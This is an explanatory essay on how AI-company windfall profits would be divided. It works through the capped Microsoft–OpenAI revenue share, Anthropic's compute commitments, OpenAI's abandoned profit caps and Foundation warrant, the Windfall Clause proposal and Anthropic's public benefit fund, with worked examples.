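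Later funding from suppliers depends on how the business develops. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's agreement limits its stake to 12 per cent. A supplier with terms like Google's can invest more once success is more likely, but whether this is a bargain depends on the price it pays.

### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

A revenue share gives a partner a percentage of sales, whether or not the company makes a profit. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent. If a business makes 30 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue before the payment, a 20 per cent share takes two-thirds of that profit. If it makes only 10 cents, the payment turns the profit into a loss.

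The two companies changed the arrangement in April 2026. Under OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, but only up to a total cap. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC's source, gives the rate as 20 per cent. The companies did not announce the size of the cap. The Information reported that it is $38 billion, which Reuters could not immediately confirm in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026).

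If R is the revenue that counts towards the cap, Microsoft receives

min(0.2 × R, $38 billion).

At 20 per cent of revenue, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. If revenue totalled $100 billion, Microsoft would get $20 billion. If it totalled $1 trillion, Microsoft would get $38 billion, or 3.8 per cent, instead of the $200 billion it would get without a cap. OpenAI would keep the other $162 billion, though some of that could still benefit Microsoft, which owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI.

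The old contract's uncapped share may have been less valuable to Microsoft than it appears, though. Payments were due only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence. A breakthrough that made OpenAI extremely profitable might therefore also have ended Microsoft's revenue share. Microsoft accepted a cap in the new contract, but its payments continue regardless of technical progress, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) explains.

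Besides its share of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. If Microsoft builds a profitable service on those models, the profit may never pass through OpenAI's accounts. But the licence is no longer exclusive, so Microsoft may face competitors selling the same models.

OpenAI and Microsoft had already amended their agreement in late 2025, only months before they capped the payments. The contract evidently lasts only as long as both companies prefer it to a new one. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers and needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft leverage in negotiating the new terms.

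### Computing contracts

Anthropic's computing contracts are far larger than either its debts or Microsoft's revenue share. An amendment of 10 November 2026 raised the total in its filing from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, with some payments as late as 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

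These sums grew quickly. In late September, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion and described them as largely impossible to cancel. The September and November totals may not cover exactly the same contracts. OpenAI has also made large commitments, including $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Particle News.

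A commitment differs from ordinary debt because the supplier has to provide the computing power before it can collect payment. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from arrangements that Anthropic could terminate or that would begin only if certain conditions were met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could also abandon many contracts, leaving the suppliers with unsecured claims for damages. Those claims would total far less than $900 billion, partly because damages are usually reduced by what the suppliers could earn from renting the capacity to someone else.

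Even in a good outcome, suppliers have to cover their own costs from the money they receive. Broadcom alone had $128 billion of binding purchase commitments in May 2026, mainly for inventory and nearly all due by the end of its 2028 financial year.

### How much of the money suppliers keep

Broadcom's accounts give an idea of chip margins. In the quarter to May 2026, its semiconductor business had operating income of $9.3 billion on revenue of $15.0 billion, a margin of 62 per cent. That figure excludes the cost of paying employees in shares and some other costs, and covers all of Broadcom's chips, including those for phones and networks. The whole company, including software, had a margin of 49 per cent after all operating costs. For the quarter ending in the autumn, Broadcom (2026) forecast revenue of $34.8 billion and an operating margin of about 66 per cent, again excluding some costs.

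Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. It made a loss in the next quarter. At that point, the chip designer was keeping a much larger share of its revenue than its customer Anthropic was.

Only part of what an AI company pays a cloud company goes toward chips. Suppose the AI company pays $100, and the cloud company spends $50 on chips and $25 on electricity, buildings and staff, and keeps $25. If the chip designer keeps 49 per cent of its $50 as profit, it makes $24.50, and the two suppliers together make $49.50. Counting 49 per cent of the full $100 as chip profit and then adding the cloud company's margin would count some of the same money twice.

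Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If its suppliers kept half of that as profit, they earned about 27 cents. Even if they kept only a quarter, they earned about 14 cents. These shares are invented, and Anthropic's real contracts differ a good deal from one another.

Combined margins of 25 to 50 per cent on the full $900.9 billion would give suppliers about $225 billion to $450 billion of profit before tax. This range assumes that every contract runs to completion and that margins do not fall for almost two decades. Later profits are also worth less today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar paid in 2040 is worth about 26 cents now.

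Whether suppliers would receive more in a windfall depends largely on how long their contracts run. If Anthropic rents a data centre at a fixed price for ten years and its models become twice as valuable, Anthropic and its customers keep the extra value. With a short contract, the supplier can ask for a higher price at renewal. A contract with SpaceX costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice, according to capefearadvisors. SpaceX could therefore demand better terms during a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic could leave if prices fell.

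Such shortages can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes Anthropic's third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term computing, equal to 29 per cent of the quarter's revenue.

Competition among suppliers may reduce their margins, because rival chips make it harder for any one maker to charge a high price. Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. But if demand for AI grows faster than factories and power stations can expand, all the suppliers can charge more, and a good part of the windfall would go to their shareholders. An agreement that divided only the AI companies' profits would not cover that money.

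### The FTX stake

When a shareholder in an AI company goes bankrupt, the gains on its shares can also go to its creditors. According to Unchained, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for 8 per cent of Anthropic in 2021. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its estate (the bankrupt company under court supervision) then had to sell its assets to pay creditors, many of them customers who had lost access to their money.

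In early 2024 the FTX estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic stake, 29.5 million shares, for $884 million, or about $30 a share. That was well over twice what FTX had paid. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* lists 24 buyers. The largest was ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company that bought 16.6 million shares for $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million for $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought some. The estate sold the rest of its stake later that year.

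FTX's creditors did not share in the later rise in the share price. At the $589.01 a share that investors paid in May 2026, the 29.5 million shares the estate sold would have been worth about $17.4 billion, nearly twenty times what it received. ATIC's shares would have been worth about $9.8 billion and Jane Street's about $1.9 billion, if they had kept them all. Buyers who sold earlier passed some of the gain to whoever bought from them.

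Even if the estate had kept the shares, the creditors would not automatically have received the whole gain. In January 2024 Judge John Dorsey ruled that each claim was worth what FTX owed on the day it filed for bankruptcy, Fortune (2024) reported. A customer with 100 coins of the cryptocurrency SOL therefore had a claim for about $1,600, although the coins would have cost almost $18,000 by April 2024. A higher price for the Anthropic shares could have helped customers only until they had recovered those fixed sums and any interest the court allowed. Any money left over would have gone to lower-ranking claimants and, in principle, finally to FTX's own shareholders.

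The sale looks costly now, but the estate could not have known that Anthropic would grow so much. Waiting would have meant gambling with money that FTX owed to its customers, who would have borne much of the loss if Anthropic had failed.

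## Caps on investors' returns and windfall pledges

Unlike a lender's claim, a shareholder's normally has no upper limit. In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a company that could pay each investor and employee only up to an agreed maximum. Any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it wanted to offer investors a return without promising them all the profit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

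First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected these caps to be lower because later investors took less risk. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple, apparently meaning the cap for new investors. In the announcement, OpenAI also left itself room to change the arrangement "as the world changes".

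### How a cap works

Suppose an investor puts in a sum I for a fraction s of the company and accepts a return cap of c times the investment. The investor receives

min(sE, cI),

where E is the equity value. If $1 billion buys 10 per cent with a 100x cap, the investor can never receive more than $100 billion. At an equity value of $500 billion, the 10 per cent pays $50 billion and the cap makes no difference. At $5 trillion, it would pay $500 billion without the cap, so the investor takes $100 billion and the nonprofit takes the other $400 billion.

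The cap binds once E is more than cI/s, which is $1 trillion here. Since I/s is the valuation at which the investor bought, a 100x cap binds when the company is worth more than 100 times that valuation. If later share sales dilute the investor's stake from 10 per cent to 5, the threshold rises to $2 trillion. A low multiple can still set a high threshold. For an investor who bought at a valuation of $150 billion, a 10x cap binds only above $1.5 trillion.

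A cap, unlike a liquidation preference, affects investors' returns only if the company does extremely well, which is probably why OpenAI could raise money with one.

The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. After ten such increases, a 100x cap would be about 619x, and the investor in the example would reach it only at $6.2 trillion. After twenty, it would be about 3,800x. An investor still below the cap can reach it only if the stake grows by more than 20 per cent a year on average, so a company could become enormous over several decades and never owe the nonprofit anything under the cap.

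### Who would have received OpenAI's profits

OpenAI's investors did not hold simple percentages like those in the formula. Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), a column by Matt Levine, gives the order of payment that the Wall Street Journal had reported:

| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% to earlier investors |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% to early investors and employees |
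| Next slice, of unknown size | 49% | 41% to employees, 8% to other investors, 2% to the nonprofit |
| Everything above that | 0% | 100% to the nonprofit |

Levine did not know where the third slice ended, so for illustration he assumed that Microsoft's return was capped at ten times its $13.75 billion investment, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would collect about $13 billion from the second slice and the remaining $124.5 billion from the third, where it received 49 cents of each dollar. It would reach its cap when OpenAI's total profits reached about $272 billion. Microsoft would get 51.8 per cent of the profits if they totalled $157 billion and 13.75 per cent if they totalled $1 trillion.

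The $272 billion figure depends on a multiple that Levine made up for one investor, so it is weak evidence of where all the caps ended, although people have since quoted it as an estimate of that. Bulios' *Microsoft targets $92 billion return on OpenAI investment* gives a lower figure for what Microsoft hoped to earn. If $92 billion had been the cap, Microsoft would have reached it at about $179 billion of profits. Other investors' caps, some as high as 100x, could have raised the total well above $272 billion.

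### What the nonprofit gave up

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps, and the nonprofit exchanged its claim to the excess for 26 per cent of the company's stock and a warrant for more. Call the most that investors and employees could have received under the old caps K. Leaving out the nonprofit's 2 per cent of the third slice, its old claim paid E − K once E was larger than K, and nothing below that. The new stake pays 0.26E. The old claim was worth more if

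E − K > 0.26E, or E > K/0.74.

With K at $272 billion, the two are equal at about $368 billion. With K at $1 trillion, they are equal at $1.35 trillion.

| Equity value | 26% stake | Old claim if K is $272 billion | Old claim if K is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $78 billion | $28 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $228 billion | $0 |
| $2 trillion | $520 billion | $1.73 trillion | $1 trillion |
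| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $9 trillion |

OpenAI's valuation at the time was about $500 billion. If K was $272 billion, the nonprofit gave up a claim worth $228 billion for a 26 per cent stake worth $130 billion. In the table, the old claim is worth nothing if K was $1 trillion, but this understates its value because nobody knew what OpenAI would eventually be worth. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of reaching $2.5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, so that its average value was $500 billion. The old claim would pay the $1.5 trillion above K in the good case, or $300 billion on average, while the 26 per cent stake would be worth $130 billion on average.

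The comparison leaves out several factors. K would have risen if OpenAI had raised more capital under new caps, or if the old caps grew by 20 per cent a year. New investors might have insisted on uncapped shares and taken part of the excess. For the 26 per cent stake, the table omits the warrant and the dilution from later share sales.

It also assumes that OpenAI would be worth the same under either structure, whereas OpenAI believed that conventional stock would help it grow. The extra growth would have to be large for the 26 per cent to match the old claim. If K was $272 billion, an OpenAI worth $500 billion with the caps would need to be worth $877 billion without them, and one worth $2 trillion with the caps would need to be worth about $6.6 trillion.

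### The argument over ending the caps

In a May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did now that there were many strong companies. If competition keeps profits down, investors' returns will seldom reach the caps, and the nonprofit loses little by giving them up. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that there would be no need to remove caps that nobody expects to reach. He took investors' reported dislike of the caps as a sign that investors still expected huge gains.

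Investors could have had other reasons. Levine pointed out that buyers of ordinary OpenAI stock would first have to value Microsoft's peculiar claim, which would make the stock hard to sell. Still, Altman's argument works only if the caps were very high. Investors already valued OpenAI at more than $272 billion, so if the caps ended anywhere near that figure, the company could exceed them without dominating AGI.

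OpenAI also said it needed the money. Altman thought the company would probably have to go public to pay for more powerful models, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors in two earlier rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not remove the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might demand uncapped shares, but sees no reason to lift the caps on money already invested. He also doubts that people who had bought at a valuation below $200 billion would ask for refunds when the company was worth $500 billion. That seems right, but some investors had other leverage. SoftBank had not yet paid $22.5 billion of its promised investment, and approved the payment around the time the restructuring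 went through. According to Obsolete, Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, and agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. The higher figure can be right only if OpenAI was worth far more than its valuation, at which the part of the company that the nonprofit did not receive was worth about $370 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave a more cautious estimate of "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars".

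Lovely considered a much larger outcome of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 per cent of that. Mowshowitz called the calculation "deeply silly", but agreed that most of the money OpenAI might ever make was above the old caps.

Nobody outside the negotiations can determine the amount, because OpenAI has not published the full set of caps or the size of the warrant. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article suggests that the board may have designed the warrant as a fair replacement for the caps. That is possible, but the warrant would have to be very large to replace a claim to everything above K.

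### The attorneys general and the Musk trial

A nonprofit may not sell its assets for less than they are worth, and state attorneys general can go to court if it does. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* explains that OpenAI fell under the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is registered. Both decided in October 2025 not to object, on conditions that mainly concern safety and the nonprofit's control of the company. In the agreement with California, OpenAI's board stated that the exchange was fair, and the attorney general kept the right to act later. Mowshowitz and Lovely both consider the conditions better than they had feared and the financial terms poor. The decisions not to object are weaker than a finding that the price was right, since attorneys general, according to Astral Codex Ten, try not to second-guess a board unless there is clear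 fraud.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued it. He claimed that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning his donations into a for-profit business, with Microsoft's help. Michigan Public (2026) reported that if he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland in 2026. In May the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Musk's lawyer planned to appeal, though the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

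The caps came up in the dispute over whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue and did so in August 2024. He argued that the breach was complete, or known to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's date is also hard to reconcile with Levine's account, which still described a cap on Microsoft's return in October 2024. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to end the caps or whether the nonprofit received enough in exchange.

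### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI could end its profit caps because its investors wanted this and the nonprofit's board agreed. A promise to an independent organisation would be harder to withdraw. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract containing such a promise, developing an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. While huge profits were still unlikely, an AI company would promise to donate part of any it later made. The other party to the contract, called the distributor, would spend the money for the common good. OpenAI was one of several funders of the research.

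The donation depends on the company's annual profit before tax as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice:

| Slice of annual profit, as a percentage of world output | Part of the slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and the company earns $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 per cent of the next $900 billion ($9 billion) and 20 per cent of the last $1 trillion ($200 billion). The total is $209 billion, a little over 10 per cent of its profit.

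O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration, and the rates would have been low for any company that has ever existed. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent of world output and would have owed nothing. The researchers found no company in history that would have reached the 20 per cent bracket.

OpenAI's old caps would have given away far more than the Windfall Clause would. If a company earned $500 billion a year for ten years while world output stayed at $100 trillion, it would donate $4 billion a year under the Windfall Clause, or $40 billion of the $5 trillion it earned. If a nonprofit instead had a claim to everything above $1 trillion, it would get $4 trillion, ignoring tax.

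### What a company risks by signing

Low rates were meant to make the promise cheap enough to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year for ever, starting in 2060. Discounting later payments at 10 per cent a year, they put the average cost of the promise at $649 million in today's value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The more usual division by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion.)

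That cost rises steeply as windfall profits become more likely and closer in time. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of earning them and payments would start in ten years, the same promise costs about $207 billion on average. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with a clear prospect of windfall profits would be less likely to sign, and the leading AI companies are much closer to having that prospect than they were in 2019.

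The legal argument for the windfall clause also depends on its cost being low. Directors of a Delaware company may give its money to charity if they believe the gift helps the company, for example through goodwill, but the gift has to be reasonable. Courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide. But a company with profits equal to a tenth of world output would owe about 18 per cent of them under the clause.

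O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs it. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for the head of what was then a small company, but they were worth far less when Facebook granted them. This argument is sensible for a promise that costs $1 billion, but shareholders would have a much better case against one that costs $207 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, probably have somewhat more freedom to make such a promise, because they must also weigh a public purpose.

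### Breaking or avoiding the promise

If the distributor takes on duties in return for the donations, the clause is an ordinary contract. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a one-sided promise to a charity can bind the donor in the United States. But *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, argues that courts' usual way of calculating damages would probably not compensate the distributor for its loss. A company might then find it cheaper to break the promise and pay the damages.

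A company that owed $209 billion for a single year could spend $20 billion on its legal defence and still gain on average, if that improved its chance of escaping payment by ten percentage points. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal costs. They also want small donations to begin well before a windfall, partly because a company that has been paying for years would struggle to claim that it never meant to be bound.

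A company could try to avoid the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent the simplest version of this by counting the profits of the whole group, wherever it earns them. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal in Delaware, where a company must allow for its debts before paying dividends. If the company sold its AI system to one that hasn't signed, it would make a large profit and owe a donation on it.

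Splitting the company up looks more dangerous. If the business earning $2 trillion became four separate companies with the same shareholders, each earning $500 billion, each would owe $4 billion, and the total owed would fall from $209 billion to $16 billion. To prevent this, the contract would have to treat the four as one for as long as the promise lasts. It would be harder to stop a company from reducing its profit by spending more on staff and computers or by cutting prices, though a price cut would at least pass some of the gain to customers.

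No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, and EA Forum's *Windfall clause* describes it as a proposed mechanism. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) say in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the main difficulty is giving companies a reason to join and to believe that the others will keep their word. A company that signs alone offers investors less than its rivals do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could pay the distributor in non-voting shares and sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the distributor's. This would make it easier to raise money, but each sale of preferred shares could reduce what the distributor receives from a windfall.

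## Charitable stakes: foundation shares, warrants and donated equity

A company can set aside shares for charitable purposes instead of promising part of its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside shares this way. A charity that owns a fraction s of a company with equity value E has a claim worth sE. This claim has no threshold or upper limit, but it loses value whenever the company does. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns its shares outright. Anthropic put shares into a company it owns, and its founders and many of its employees have promised to give away some of their own shares.

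### OpenAI's owners

After OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47 per cent of the company, worth about $235 billion at the valuation Quartz reported.

By the following April OpenAI had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That valuation includes the new money, so the older shares were worth $730 billion, a figure Verdict also gives. The new investors therefore got 14.3 per cent of the company (122/852). The last two columns below show the estimated effect on everyone else.

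| Owner | October 2025 | Value | After the $122 billion round | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23.1% | $197 billion |
| Employees and earlier investors | 47% | $235 billion | 40.3% | $343 billion |
| Buyers of the new shares | – | – | 14.3% | $122 billion |

Microsoft's true percentage is somewhat higher, because it also bought some of the new shares. The Foundation's may be a little lower. When OpenAI announced the round, it put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion", but 26 per cent of $730 billion is $190 billion. The Foundation may therefore have held about 25 per cent before the round, perhaps because employees had received new shares, and about 21 per cent after it. Part of the dilution may not have happened yet, because Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI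 goes public or reaches a technological milestone.

OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it may raise up to $9 billion more (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Even the full $20 billion would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point. That stake was then worth roughly $270 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, even though the Foundation's percentage had fallen.

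Dilution can still harm the Foundation. Four more rounds, each as large relative to the company as the $122 billion one, would reduce its stake from 22.3 per cent to 12 per cent.

### The Foundation's warrant

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later on terms fixed now. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The growth rate g that this requires is given by

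(1 + g)^15 = 10, so g = 10^(1/15) − 1, or about 16.6 per cent a year.

The target applies to the share price, which rises more slowly than the company's valuation when the company sells new shares. Between October 2025 and the $122 billion round, OpenAI's valuation rose by 70 per cent, but each share gained only about 46 per cent. By November 2026 a share was worth a little over twice its 2025 price, if OpenAI had issued few other shares. The share price would then need to rise by just under 12 per cent a year to reach the target by 2040.

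OpenAI explains that the Foundation receives more equity the further the price exceeds the set price at the end of the 15 years. This fits a standard warrant, which is worth

n × max(P − X, 0),

where n is the number of shares it covers, P is the final share price and X is the set price. If the price ends at nine times its 2025 level, the warrant pays nothing. If it ends at eleven times, the Foundation gains one 2025 share price for every share covered.

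OpenAI has not published n, but the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 contains some evidence about it. At the end of that year, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reproduces part of a New York Times article. The $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the warrant.

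A standard option-pricing formula can turn that value into a rough number of shares. The result depends heavily on volatility, meaning how much the share price is likely to move in a year. If volatility is 60 per cent, a 15-year right to buy a share at about ten times today's price is worth about half as much as a share, so $26.8 billion corresponds to about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 shares. If volatility is 40 per cent, each right is worth less, so the warrant must cover about a fifth. The warrant covers more shares than this if accountants marked its value down because nobody can trade it, as they may have done. The next table uses a tenth and a fifth, and ignores the slight fall in the share price that the warrant's new shares would cause.

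| Share price in 2040 compared with October 2025 | Foundation's original shares | Warrant covering a tenth | Warrant covering a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $650 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 10 times | $1.3 trillion | $0 | $0 |
| 20 times | $2.6 trillion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| 30 times | $3.9 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

Later funding rounds do not change the second column, because the Foundation keeps the same number of shares when OpenAI issues new ones. At thirty times the 2025 share price, OpenAI would be worth at least $15 trillion, and the Foundation would have $5.9 trillion even with the larger warrant. Its old claim to nearly everything above the caps would probably have paid far more.

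OpenAI expects the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. But Microsoft started with slightly more stock, so unless Microsoft sells some shares, the prediction depends on the Foundation's warrant.

The timing could matter as much as the number of shares. If the price reached thirty times its 2025 level in 2034 and then fell to eight times by 2040, shareholders who sold in 2034 would have made large gains, but the warrant would expire worthless unless its terms allow the Foundation to use it early. OpenAI's public description doesn't specify whether they do, what happens to the warrant if another company buys OpenAI, or whether the target price falls when OpenAI pays a large dividend. Without that adjustment, OpenAI could make its shareholders very rich by paying out most of its profits while its share price stayed below the target.

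### Anthropic's fund

In October 2026, a month before it went public, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It gave the fund 846,840,960 shares, or 5 per cent of all its shares at the end of June, counting those that employees and others had rights to receive. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. They have no voting rights, but according to Anthropic's filing, such shares generally become ordinary voting shares when an outsider buys them.

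Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) made the 5 per cent contribution subject to stockholders' approval. The stock market filing eight days later described the contribution as complete and did not mention a vote, as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out. The flotation has since diluted the stake. Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares to the public and business partners, which would have reduced the fund's stake to about 4.6 per cent.

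The fund can also grow. Under Anthropic's announcement, the board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by 50 per cent from a starting level. On one reading, each step is a rise equal to half the starting level, so a share price increase from $83 to $830, a gain of nine times the starting level, would make eighteen steps.

The wording of the filing, which Token Runner quotes, rules that reading out. Each milestone is 50 per cent above the previous one, beginning with the offer price, so the steps compound. The price at milestone k is

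$83 × 1.5^k.

The fifth milestone is at about $630 and the sixth at about $945, so a tenfold rise passes five of them. At each one the board may add up to 2 new shares for every 100 that already exist, including the fund's own. If it always adds the maximum, and Anthropic issues no other shares, the fund's part of the company after k steps is

1 − 0.95/1.02^k.

| Milestone | Share price | Most the fund could hold |
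|---|---|---|
| At the start | $83 | 5% |
| First | $124.50 | 6.9% |
| Second | $186.75 | 8.7% |
| Third | $280 | 10.5% |
| Fourth | $420 | 12.2% |
| Fifth | $630 | 14.0% |

Eighteen steps would have raised the fund's stake to 33.5 per cent. If Anthropic were worth $15 trillion, ten times its value at the offer price, that stake would be worth about $5 trillion, compared with $2.1 trillion after five steps.

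The share price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and it must also average above the milestone over the ten days before the new shares are issued. The fund does not have to return shares under this rule if the price falls later. In that respect it is better off than the OpenAI Foundation, whose warrant depends on the price at the end of 15 years.

But the Foundation's warrant is a contractual right, whereas Anthropic's board "may, in its discretion," add shares, and it could follow its published rules without ever adding any. The directors would decide whether to give away stock worth about $45 billion at the first milestone and about $230 billion at the fifth. Other shareholders would be diluted and might object more as the sums grew.

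### What it means for Anthropic to own the fund

Anthropic is the sole owner of the fund, a limited liability company. Suppose a company worth $100 has 100 shares. Its wholly owned subsidiary holds five, and outsiders hold the other 95. The outsiders also own the subsidiary indirectly, through the company, so they still own the whole $100. Their stake falls to $95 only when the subsidiary gives its five shares to somebody else.

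Anthropic's accounts follow the same logic. The fund's shares legally exist, but Anthropic does not count them as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them. Anthropic would pay any dividend on them to a company it owns, so the other shareholders have not yet given anything up, though they may expect to.

Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund distributes. The fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. If a charity with its own board held the shares, it would have a legal duty to use them for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general could enforce that duty. No outside charity has a comparable claim on Anthropic's fund. If a later board wanted to spend the money differently, the main obstacles would probably be Anthropic's public statements and its duties as a public benefit corporation.

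Anthropic chose a limited liability company for its flexibility. US charities must serve charitable purposes, which can make it hard for them to pay cash to people who are not poor or otherwise in need. A limited liability company could pay every worker in an affected industry without checking who was in need. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", and Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) notes that the company gave AI's effects on the labour market as an example. Anthropic has also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, though Token Runner found that promise only in the announcement, not in the filing.

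### Pledges by founders and employees

Anthropic counts roughly 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to the public good. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points. The other 15 or so, worth more than $200 billion at the offer price, come from promises by the seven co-founders and from employees' donations, which Anthropic matches. Anthropic has not published how much of the 15 points comes from founders, employees or its matching.

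The founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their shares, though Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80 per cent of their wealth. A founder with 1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would give away $12 billion and keep $3 billion. If the company were worth $15 trillion, the same founder would give away $120 billion and keep $30 billion. The amount donated therefore grows with the company's value, though the founders would still be very rich.

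A pledge of this kind is weaker than a transfer of shares. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, but the charity must show that someone made the promise to it. The founders have publicly promised to give without naming a recipient or a date, so it is hard to see who could sue if one of them changed their mind. Death, divorce or a quarrel among the founders could also complicate the pledge. The main reasons to trust it are the founders' reputation and the fact that they made it when Anthropic was founded and have repeated it now that the shares are valuable.

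About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, in which an employee pledges shares and the company adds its own donation. The programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4 per cent of its operating expenses. Because the company has recorded this cost in its accounts, it is stronger evidence than a statement of intent. How firmly a pledge binds an employee depends on the agreement. Once a charity owns the shares, the employee cannot take them back, however much they rise in value.

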